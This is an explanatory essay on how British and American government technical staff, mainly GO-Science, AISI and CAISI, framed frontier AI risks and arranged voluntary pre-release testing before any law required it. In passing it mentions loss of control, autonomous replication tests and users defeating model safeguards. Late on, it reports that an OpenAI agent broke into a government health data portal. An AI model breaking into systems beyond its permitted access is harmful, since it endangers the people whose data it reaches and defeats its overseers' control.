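# How government technical staff define AI risks before legislatures act

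## What does it mean to define a risk before there is a law?

Government technical staff have usually been working on artificial intelligence (AI) for some time before a legislature debates a bill on it. Technical staff here means civil servants, specialists on secondment and official advisers whom governments hire for their scientific or engineering knowledge. They identify hazards that seem to deserve attention, choose terms and measurements for them, and outline what a government could do. They do this without a statute that defines the risk, and often without one that tells them to look for it.

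The UK government described the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, before Parliament had passed any Act about such models. On 26 October 2023, a week before an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it published a discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, that grouped the risks under three headings: societal harms, such as a degraded supply of information or biased decisions; misuse, where someone uses a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon; and loss of control, where a system acts on its own in ways its makers did not intend. General law on data protection, equality and computer misuse covered some of what people might do with these models, but no statute required developers to test whether a model could help an attacker, or to tell the government the result.

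The discussion paper opened with a notice that it did not represent a policy position. A day later, the UK government published a companion document, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which listed nine safety processes that AI companies might adopt and carried a similar disclaimer. Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, nonetheless claimed in the government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), that the UK was the first country to summarise these risks formally.

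### Noticing, defining and drafting

Noticing a hazard, defining it as a public problem and drafting options for dealing with it are different tasks. They are easy to confuse in the UK case because officials did all three within about seven months.

Noticing a risk is the closest to ordinary science. Between April and September 2023, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) consulted more than 50 experts and read the literature to work out what future models might be able to do. Somebody can check a claim that a model can help people break into a computer network, and it may turn out to be wrong.

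Defining a risk adds a judgement that public authorities should deal with the hazard, and that it deserves their time ahead of others. GO-Science wrote that it was using "the government's chosen definition" of frontier AI, and the UK government also chose its list of risks. The discussion paper listed societal harms alongside misuse and loss of control. In its *AI Safety Summit introduction*, the government named only misuse and loss of control as the areas of particular focus, but said it did not mean to minimise wider societal risks and pointed to the Council of Europe and other bodies working on other harms. The two lists differ because people had decided what the summit was for, not because of any discovery about AI.

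Drafting options is a separate task. The UK government described its October 2023 list of nine processes as a potential menu for a very small number of companies. The list included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and giving outsiders a way to report flaws. Many leading companies had committed to six of the nine in July, so most of the remedies were in circulation three months before the government published its statement of the problem. Since the 1970s, political scientists have described policy developing in this order, with solutions appearing before the problem is defined.

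### Kingdon's three streams

The best-known description is John Kingdon's, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon interviewed more than 240 participants in US federal policy-making, most of them in health and transportation, according to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*. He started from the "garbage can" model, which other scholars built in 1972 to describe decisions in universities and other complex organisations. In such organisations, problems, solutions and people move more or less independently, and the outcome depends a good deal on which of them happen to meet. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe Kingdon's version as a theory for conditions of ambiguity, when there is more than one way of thinking about the same problem. Early AI policy fits that description well.

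Kingdon distinguished the agenda from policy alternatives, which people often lump together as "influence". The agenda is the set of problems to which people in and around government are paying serious attention at a given time. Policy alternatives are the worked-out options that decision-makers choose from once a problem has their attention. He divided the activity that shapes both into three streams.

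In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem that demands action. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023), an analysis of US federal AI strategy documents, lists what people use to make that case: focusing events such as accidents, quantitative indicators, and feedback from existing programmes. All of these are scarce when a hazard is new. In 2023 nobody could point to a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, an agreed index of danger, or a regulator's files on earlier cases. Officials who wanted to show there was a problem had to rely on tests, expert opinion and scenarios.

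In the policy stream, loose networks of specialists work on possible solutions. Kingdon compared the early ideas to a "primeval soup", in which many float around and few survive. Specialists revise them, combine them and get one another used to them. The ideas that survive tend to look technically workable, affordable and consistent with the values of the people who would have to adopt them. The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups and the make-up of the current government.

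A policy window is a short period in which someone can join the three. An external crisis may open one. Policy entrepreneurs, who put time and reputation into getting an issue onto the agenda, may also open one, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes in a review of this literature. Windows close quickly, and few people can develop a sound technical proposal from scratch while one is open. An option that specialists have already drafted therefore has an advantage over a better one that nobody has written down. This timing advantage is much of the case for paying attention to technical staff.

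Kingdon also found that a visible cluster of participants (the president, senior appointees, prominent members of Congress, the press, the parties) mostly sets the agenda, while a hidden cluster of career civil servants, congressional staff, academics and analysts mostly shapes the alternatives. Recent writers do not always divide the groups this way. In the usage that Brookings reports, the "visible" policy entrepreneurs are interest groups, advocates and lobbyists, and the "hidden" ones are analysts, academics and researchers.

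The UK case only partly fits Kingdon's division. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave the speech that drew attention to the subject, and officials and outside experts supplied the papers, but those papers stated the problem itself as well as the alternatives. Kingdon did his interviews in fields where Washington had run large programmes for decades and most participants already had a working idea of what was wrong with hospital costs or the railways. With frontier AI, politicians had to ask specialists what the problem was. Schiff uses another scholar's term, "problem broker", for people who help to turn conditions into problems, and it probably describes technical staff in this field better than a strict reading of Kingdon would. Kingdon's theory was also built to explain why governments take issues up, not whether they go on to pass laws.

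### How a definition points to a remedy

A problem definition is a statement of what is wrong, who or what causes it and what kind of remedy would fit. Rochefort and Cobb (1993), in *Problem Definition, Agenda Access, and Policy Choice*, argued that defining the problem continues throughout the policy process, from first raising an issue to designing programmes and passing laws. If they are right, the words an official picked for a discussion paper can still influence a clause of a bill years later.

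In a 1989 article in Political Science Quarterly, the political scientist Deborah Stone examined the part of the definition that concerns causes. She argued that people fight over causes in politics because a story about causes also implies who is to blame and who should fix the problem. She sorted these stories into four kinds: accidental, intentional, inadvertent and mechanical. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* illustrates the accidental kind with hurricanes and floods, which are nobody's fault, and the intentional kind with companies that chose profit over controlling their pollution. In an inadvertent story, someone acts on purpose but does not foresee or intend the harm. In a mechanical story, the harm comes through something that has no will of its own but that people have designed or trained to act as it does. A condition that people attribute to fate rarely reaches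 the agenda, so anyone who wants action has to present it as something other than an accident.

Suppose someone gets around a chatbot's safeguards and uses it to write software for a cyberattack. If we see the problem as a criminal's behavior, the remedy is to catch the attacker, and perhaps to have the company watch for suspicious use.

The UK government's discussion paper supports at least three other accounts of what causes the risk. Officials reported that safeguards in frontier models are not robust, that users have deliberately defeated them, and that the weakness affects all kinds of machine-learning models despite thousands of published papers on it. This suggests that the cause is an unsolved research problem and that a government should fund research. Officials also compared AI developers to companies that emit carbon. Society bears much of the harm, competitors are racing to release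 products, and a company that spends more on safety than its rivals may fall behind. If that is the cause, more research will not fix it, because a company may lack the incentive to use the results. The natural remedies are liability or a rule that binds every competitor at once. Finally, officials wrote that safety testing had no established standards and that governments had little capacity to check models from outside, which suggests a need for a standards body and a staff of testers.

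The facts of the attack are the same in every version, and the causes could all be real at once. The versions differ in who has to act and who pays. The government concluded that the world needed more research into AI risk, which was a defensible reading of very uncertain evidence. More research was also the remedy that required the least of the companies, and ministers could pursue it without going to Parliament.

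### Degrees of mandate

How far technical staff can follow a definition depends on the strength of their mandate, which is their legal or political authority for a task.

A minister's decision is the weakest and quickest basis for defining a risk before there is a law. Officials wrote the October 2023 papers because ministers wanted material for a summit, and the UK government "encouraged" companies to publish their safety policies. Companies could decline without breaking any law, and a later minister could have dropped the subject without explanation.

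A budget line gives staff money and some sign of the legislature's approval. In the US spending agreement for fiscal year 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI), which no statute had created. Such funding pays for people and computers, but it runs out unless Congress renews it, and it gives the staff no power over anyone outside government.

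An executive order goes further, because a president can instruct many agencies at once and set deadlines. President Biden's order on AI of 30 October 2023 directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to write guidelines for testing AI systems. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

"Before there is a law" can mean that no law tells officials to study a risk, or that no law obliges companies to do anything about it. A country can have the first kind of law without the second. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NIST to develop a framework for managing the risks of AI systems, and NIST published it in January 2023. A statute lasts until a legislature changes it, so the act gave technical staff about as firm an authority to describe AI risks as American law provides. The framework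 was still voluntary, because Congress had said that it should be.

### Terms for measuring a risk

Companies and courts can apply a definition only if it specifies something to measure. Officials working on AI have used a small set of terms for the thing to be measured.

Frontier AI is itself hard to define. The UK government defined it as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". If "today" means October 2023, the category grows every year as smaller and cheaper models match the best ones from that month. If "today" means the current date, the category stays small, and a model can drop out of it without changing. This ambiguity does little harm in a discussion paper but would cause trouble in a statute.

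An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves under stated conditions. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or government treats a model as needing extra safeguards. A compute threshold is a number of training operations (the individual calculations used to train a model) above which a rule applies to the model. Training operations are easier to measure than abilities, but they are only an indirect measure of what a model can do.

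The UK government used the broader phrase "risk threshold" in its list of processes. One example was the aim of not releasing a system that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. The government wanted companies to tie each threshold to specific observations, so that people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed it. It also acknowledged that the science of evaluation was too new for such observations to catch every risk reliably, and advised companies to consider expert forecasts and unexpected findings too.

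Any such threshold depends on a view about acceptable risk, meaning the probability and severity of harm that a responsible authority has decided to tolerate. In October 2023, no public authority had set that limit for frontier AI. The government suggested that companies set their own thresholds in consultation with outsiders, including government.

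## Who are the technical staff, and what can they do without a statute?

### Britain's first frontier AI staff

When ministers decided in 2023 to examine the risks of frontier AI, the British government employed almost nobody who could do it. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June of a new taskforce inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) counted one frontier AI researcher in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants. He was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience in the field and had paused his PhD in April to take the job.

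Hogarth spent the summer hiring, and by 7 September, after 11 weeks, the Taskforce claimed a team with more than 50 years of collective experience at the frontier of AI. It did not publish a headcount, and 50 years could mean eight people or 20, so the figure suggests a fast start but doesn't establish the team's size. According to the report, some staff had worked at DeepMind or Microsoft, and others at Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety or the Center for Human-Compatible AI, all of which study how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. Yarin Gal, who ran a machine-learning group at Oxford, became research director and kept his university post. The founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, came on secondment to design tests of AI's social effects.

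The Taskforce also worked with outside testers. ARC Evals, another non-profit, had already examined OpenAI and Anthropic models before release for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to copy themselves and keep going without human help. Trail of Bits, a security firm, worked on the overlap between AI and cyberattacks. These partnerships let a department with no methods of its own begin testing quickly, but people outside government had already chosen some of the dangers to test for. Two months later, autonomous replication was on the government's own list of priorities.

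The Taskforce was legally an ordinary part of DSIT, though Hogarth's team liked to call it a start-up inside government. The department's most senior civil servant answered for its spending, ministers answered for it in Parliament, and its staff were subject to the usual rules on conflicts of interest and later jobs. It had no powers over companies, but Hogarth reported to Rishi Sunak as well as to the Technology Secretary, and Ollie Ilott, who had run Sunak's domestic private office, became the Taskforce's director. Direct access to the prime minister is probably the best substitute for a law obliging anyone to cooperate, but only while the prime minister stays interested.

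### The AI Security Institute

In November 2023 the government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Kyle (2025), then Technology Secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three functions: testing advanced AI systems, researching AI safety, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. According to the department, AISI is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for companies' decisions to release models. Companies share information with it voluntarily.

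DSIT built this capacity inside the state for two main reasons. Most testing of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that made them, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge. To judge whether a model gives useful advice on making a weapon, a tester has to know what useful advice looks like, and governments are reluctant to share that knowledge with private firms.

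AISI is now far larger than the team Hogarth started with. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, reports that the institute received £240 million from the government in 2025, has an annual budget of about £66 million and employs more than 100 technical staff. They come from AI companies, safety organisations and universities, and many took a pay cut to join. They work under strict non-disclosure agreements, so the public hears little of what they think about the models they test.

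Andy Burnham abolished DSIT in July 2026, on his first day as prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists AISI among the responsibilities moving to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, along with AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption. Burnham could move AISI by announcement because no statute fixed where it belonged. Hogarth, by then AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The risk is greater for AISI because its staff could earn more elsewhere. But AISI is now closer to the prime minister than it was in DSIT, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, attends cabinet.

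### The American institute

The executive branch also created the US counterpart, which has had a harder time. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST as the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's October 2023 executive order. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It survived the revocation of Biden's order because the new administration chose to keep it.

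CAISI manages voluntary testing agreements with AI companies, evaluates foreign models and, in theory, coordinates other federal agencies on AI risks. No statute sets out these duties, although some members of Congress want one. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its total funding for the year at about $15 million, because it also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising government technology. By Transformer's count, AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Mint column's figure of £66 million for AISI is consistent with that funding ratio at current exchange rates.

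CAISI is small but has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning language models and sat on the UK Taskforce's first advisory board. The same few people work on both sides of the Atlantic, which helps the two institutes understand each other but probably narrows the range of views inside them.

CAISI has good staff but not much influence. In April 2026 the White House removed its head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The Commerce Department also used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI appears to have tested the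 model in question days beforehand, and its new head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. According to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the tests had little effect on it.

Transformer relied partly on unnamed sources, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety work, so its reporters may be quick to see neglect. But the removals are facts, and each took only an administrative decision. Transformer also observed that OpenAI and Anthropic, in documents published with recent models, credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is weaker evidence, because CAISI may have found flaws that the companies or the government preferred to keep quiet.

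AISI has no power to regulate either, yet it seems to carry more weight within its own government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser. Personal connections like this provide much of the influence that a statute otherwise would.

### Making policy from a vague instruction

Staff at both institutes do more than carry out orders, because the orders are rarely specific enough. For *Policy Bureaucracy* (2005), Edward Page and Bill Jenkins interviewed well over a hundred middle-ranking civil servants in UK departments. They found that these officials do much of the detailed work of making policy, often starting with little more than a line from a manifesto, a remark in a speech, or some idea of what the minister disliked last time. The officials draft something the minister would probably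 accept, and ask for a decision when a choice looks political. Page and Jenkins called this "invited authority". Ministers have control, but they often exercise it because an official has noticed a question and brought it to them.

The government gave AISI a vague mission, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Nobody can test a model for surprise. The 2023 founding paper narrowed the mission to four areas: abilities that could help people do harm, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. These are still far too broad for an experiment. Someone has to decide which biological tasks to set a model, how much help counts as dangerous, and which results to report to the minister. These choices rarely look political to the person making them, so a minister may never see them.

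Page and Jenkins also described the "improvised expertise" of officials who changed posts every few years and learned each new subject on the job. For AI testing, the government hired specialists instead. Ministers can usually follow a generalist's draft and argue with it, but few could argue with a specialist about whether a test of autonomous replication measures the right thing, so their approval of a specialist's work may mean less. This concern applies mainly to how officials describe a risk. The Mythos episode suggests that politicians have no difficulty overruling or ignoring the specialists when deciding how to act on that description.

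### Staff who work for legislatures

Legislators have their own advisers, so they don't have to rely on what the executive tells them. In Washington, the Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, answers questions from members and committees in confidence and writes reports on pending issues. It describes options without recommending any. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. It set up a science and technology assessment team in 2019 and published a framework for checking how federal agencies use AI in 2021. In the UK Parliament, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) has written short, reviewed briefings for MPs and peers since 1989. It also avoids recommending policies.

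Congress also takes on scientists and technologists as temporary fellows. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run congressional fellowships since 1973, and TechCongress, a non-profit, has placed technologists with members and committees since 2016. Unlike an analyst at CRS, a fellow works for a particular office, usually for about a year, and can help to draft a bill or prepare questions for a hearing. Outside organisations often pay the fellows, which gives Congress cheap expertise and the funders some say in what kind it gets.

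Until 1995 Congress had a larger source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress created it in 1972 under a board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. OTA's staff, about 200 people near the end, spent a year or more on a subject with help from an outside panel that included people with opposing interests. They then published a long report that set out several courses of action and the likely consequences of each. In Kingdon's terms, OTA produced policy alternatives for the legislature.

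The new Republican majority stopped funding OTA in 1995 as part of a wider effort to cut Congress's own budget. Critics had complained that its studies took too long to be of use in a legislative session and duplicated work by GAO, CRS and the National Academies. The first complaint had some merit, since a report that takes 18 months would be a poor guide to AI models that developers replace within a few months. The second is less convincing. CRS summarises existing knowledge and GAO mostly examines government programmes, and after 1995 neither had a large staff whose main job was to work out, over a long period, what Congress might do about a new technology. GAO's newer team has filled part of the gap. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, and could revive the office by funding it.

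An OTA would not have solved the problem of access, however. Legislative staff have a firm legal basis for their work, and GAO has a statutory right to see agency records, but none of these bodies runs a laboratory for testing unreleased AI models, so they depend on people in the executive for that. Even getting a meeting can be slow in Britain. The Business and Trade Committee (2026), a committee of MPs, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September asking to arrange a meeting with the institute urgently. It had first asked in July, and nobody had confirmed the request until that week.

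### What voluntary access gives and cannot compel

Once a model is on sale, government staff can test it much as any customer can. Before then they need voluntary access, which means the developer agrees to let them use the model without being legally required to. In 2023 Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI promised the UK Taskforce "deep model access", which the progress report did not define. Testers who can only type questions into a model cannot study its internal workings or fine-tune it, which means training it further to see how its behaviour changes. The Taskforce wanted enough computing power to do both.

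American officials work under similar arrangements. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that covered major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 the Trump administration announced more agreements between CAISI and leading developers, according to a federal AI policy briefing by the consultancy EY.

Such an agreement gives governments time to act before a model is released. If AISI finds that the model can break into a certain kind of system, the developer can strengthen its safeguards and the National Cyber Security Centre can warn the people who run those systems. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June 2026 that very few organisations had been able to use Mythos and Fable before Anthropic released them, that AISI was among those few, and that it used this access to identify risks in advance, according to the transcript in Westminster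 Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers get skilled testing from people with security clearances, and they can tell customers and politicians that a government has examined the product.

Testers cannot make a developer give them a particular model, provide it early enough for proper testing, fix the problems they find or delay a launch. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises *Guardrails for Growth*, a report by the Commons business committee. The committee listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten weaknesses in UK safeguards, and it wanted a separate regulator to hold the powers that AISI lacks. It also found that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also found that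 developers deal with AISI voluntarily and that regulators have no power to test systems before release, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

Ministers have defended the arrangement by pointing to its results. In August 2026 Narayan called British access to unreleased models "really, really unique", shared only with the US, and said he did not want to obsess over the mechanism. He also said he would look at regulation to force testing if circumstances changed, as ITPro's *Reports* recounted. A company has more reason to cooperate voluntarily if it believes that refusing might lead to a law.

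Outsiders will find it difficult to check how well this works. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give a running commentary on the models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But ministers have named models when they had good news to report, as in the Lords in June. A company that declined to share a model in January would have faced no legal penalty and perhaps no publicity.

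### The US order of 2 June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that made voluntary access more formal in the US. Most of the order concerns defending government computers and essential services against cyberattacks, but Section 3 deals with unreleased models.

Trump gave three departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber abilities of AI models, and to choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The departments were the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency. The director of the NSA decides whether a given model has reached the chosen level, after consulting other officials.

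The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together. The order provides for rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property to protect the developer. Section 3 ends with a clause that it must not be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

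The 30-day period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before the public can use it. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer the government two days, or none, and still comply with the text. Section 3 lets the government share its assessments with developers, but it sets out no procedure for when testers find something alarming.

The order's capability threshold also defines a risk, but narrowly. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Officials set the threshold through a classified process, so outsiders cannot check whether it is sensible or consistently applied. In 2023 the UK government wanted thresholds on which people with the same information would agree, but most people will not have the information behind this one. There is a reasonable case for secrecy, since attackers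 would learn from a published test of hacking ability what to look for, and developers would learn what to train for. But if Congress later wants to legislate, it will not have a public definition to work from.

The order does not mention CAISI, although CAISI had been testing models for years and had announced new agreements four weeks earlier. It mentions NIST only as a body through which the Commerce Secretary is to be consulted. Transformer wrote in the summer that CAISI would reportedly play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards that followed. If so, it will hold that role at the administration's discretion.

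The order had to be weak to get signed. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House invited AI executives to a ceremony in late May for a nearly identical draft, then canceled it after a night of pressure from technology figures including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump said publicly that he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to American leadership over China. Earlier drafts had reportedly allowed the government 90 days, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the cut to 30 as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. The shelved draft was also voluntary, so the dispute was about how much the government should ask for.

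Some observers doubted that participation would be voluntary in practice. Soon after the signing, TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* pointed out that companies that sell to federal agencies may feel they have to take part. Events in September gave some support to that view, although the request companies faced then went beyond the order.

### The interruption of British testing

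On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the administration wanted to make US systems secure before partners received the models, and called this its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

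By then AISI had lacked access to at least one model. Earlier in September, de Zoete had acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI did not have Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had said that no organisation outside the US had it. De Zoete added that AISI still received some of the world's most capable models early, and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The evidence points to a partial loss of access, and ministers never confirmed anything wider.

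As far as public reports show, the White House made a request, not an order. Anthropic appears to have complied. It had good reason to, because earlier in the year the administration had barred it from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A company in that position has much more to lose by disappointing the administration than by disappointing AISI.

The American position had some basis. A model that is good at finding software flaws is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed theirs, and the June order was also based on the idea of giving the US government a head start. In the week of the report, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. But AISI's testing also protects Americans, because the flaws it reports get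 fixed for every user. A delay of a few weeks could remove most of that benefit if the developer releases the model in the meantime.

British ministers spent the following weeks negotiating. On 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the White House had reversed its ban. The next day Narayan told an audience at Imperial College London that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that he credited talks with the US government and the developers, some held at the United Nations in New York and others at a gathering the King hosted in Scotland.

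Gemini 4 Argon was an odd model to single out, because the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not list the other models, so it is unclear whether AISI has now received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that he was also cautious about how long the arrangement would last, because Britain was relying on "someone else's technology".

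Narayan promised in the same speech to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Her description is accurate, and AISI's access still depends on the agreements that proved fragile in September.

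A British statute would have helped only partly. Parliament could make testing by AISI a condition of selling a model in the UK, so a company that refused would lose its British customers. The US government could still forbid the export of an unreleased model, and a developer subject to both rules would probably launch late in Britain or not at all. The statute might then keep an untested model off the British market, but AISI would still not have the model, and attackers abroad could still use it against British systems.

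## How do officials turn an unfamiliar hazard into a defined risk?

Even when officials cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, they must decide what to test it for and which results should worry them. Most of their methods come from older parts of government that plan for floods, epidemics and terrorist attacks. In the textbook order, an official scans for hazards, asks experts about them, builds scenarios, enters a bad but plausible case in a risk register, works out who could cause the harm and how, tests the technology, and writes a note for a minister. British officials did not follow this order in 2023, when the Taskforce was hiring testers while GO-Science was still consulting experts. All of these methods involve choices that are hard for a minister to see in the final result.

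### Scanning and asking experts

Horizon scanning means reading research papers, company announcements and news reports for early signs of change, then listing the developments that might matter. Much of the UK government's October 2023 discussion paper is such a list. Officials recorded what frontier models could do (such as writing working code), what they did badly (such as long projects), and what might improve them. They acknowledged that they had concentrated on evidence for risks and had left many risks out.

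When officials scan for risks, they also decide where to stop looking, and readers can easily miss that decision. Officials limited the paper to general-purpose models, following the definition the government had chosen for its summit. This excluded powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, even though officials had not found such systems harmless.

Expert elicitation is a structured way to gather expert opinion. In its strict form, officials put the same questions to each expert separately, ask for probabilities and combine the answers by a fixed rule. GO-Science used a looser method when it prepared the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, and reported the range of opinion instead of a pooled estimate. The experts' dates for a first version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across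 most tasks, ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. An average would have meant little because some of the experts did not think AGI was possible.

GO-Science also noticed that many of the people who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, while independent experts generally could not see inside the models. The best-informed people therefore had a reason to exaggerate, and officials had no neutral way to correct for that.

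GO-Science organised the paper around particular abilities and the risks that might follow from them, since a model can be dangerous without matching people at everything. This was probably the most useful decision in the paper, because testers can check a model's abilities today, without waiting to see whether a prediction about 2070 comes true. Risks that do not come from any one ability, such as a country's dependence on a few foreign suppliers, are harder to define this way.

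The phrasing of a question can also hide a judgement. GO-Science asked experts about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and most thought they would not catch up with the leading companies' models. The experts may well have been right, but a hospital's security team needs to know how far behind open models are, because a model that trails the leaders can still match their current abilities within months. AISI later measured the gap in cyber ability at 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and found a narrower gap for newer ones.

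The phrasing of an answer also matters. GO-Science concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, and added that many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely. On the same evidence, it could have written that nobody had shown the threat to be realistic. Both statements are accurate, but the published one suggests that government should act until someone proves the danger absent, whereas the alternative suggests waiting for proof that the danger exists.

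Officials can ask outsiders to check their wording. Eight experts reviewed the discussion paper, including Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of catastrophic risks, and Arvind Narayanan, who has criticised exaggerated claims about AI. They commented on it without endorsing it. A panel like this is good at catching mistakes, but readers who see the names at the front of a paper may think the experts agreed on more than they did.

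### Building scenarios

Where experts disagree this much, officials often write scenarios, detailed stories about possible futures. GO-Science began with five factors it considered uncertain and important: what AI can do, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries get along. Its staff then combined workshops with general morphological analysis, in which analysts list the possible outcomes for each factor and look for combinations that make sense together. More than 30 experts from industry and academia contributed, along with several departments.

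If each of the five factors could turn out in only three ways, there would be 243 combinations, of which GO-Science wrote up five as scenarios. In the first, "Unpredictable advanced AI", open-source developers combine several systems in the late 2020s and produce agents that can carry out complicated plans. Attacks on public services become more frequent, and by 2030 intelligence agencies find terrorist groups trying to use the tools to develop biological weapons. In the second, AI works more or less as its makers intend but puts many people out of work, and the public turns against it. A policy team can test a proposal by asking whether it would still work in each scenario. For example, a rule that applies only to large companies would not work in the first, because the dangerous systems come from open-source developers.

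GO-Science attached no probabilities to the scenarios and warned that they were not predictions. It also left out largely benign futures and new government interventions, explaining that policymakers learn more by testing a plan against difficulties. It selected the five troubled futures partly because most of its experts already believed that government would need to act. The scenarios can therefore help ministers choose between interventions, but they are not evidence that one is necessary. A minister who forgets why the futures were chosen might wrongly conclude that trouble is certain unless the government acts.

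Events have already differed from the first scenario. By the spring of 2026, closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI were completing long simulated cyberattacks without help. GO-Science had imagined agents of this kind arriving later and from different developers. On 15 June 2026, it replaced the original set of scenarios with the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which contains Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The new scenarios start from a future in which AI causes less disruption than people expected, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), so the range now seems to extend further towards the mild end. In the introduction, GO-Science described the original set as widely used across government, but it is hard to know what that means without examples of decisions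 that changed.

### Entering a risk in the national register

The UK keeps a National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. For each entry, officials describe a "reasonable worst case", meaning the worst plausible version of an event after excluding highly unlikely variations. They score how likely this scenario is and how much damage it would do, and place it on a grid. Emergency planners can then work out how many hospital beds or generators they would need.

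Most of the judgement lies in deciding what counts as "reasonable", meaning which variations are too unlikely to plan for. For a coastal flood, officials can argue from tide records and earlier floods. They have much less evidence for AI, and people who worry about frontier models worry mainly about the extreme cases that this step removes. An official can follow the method properly and still produce an entry that omits what these critics care about.

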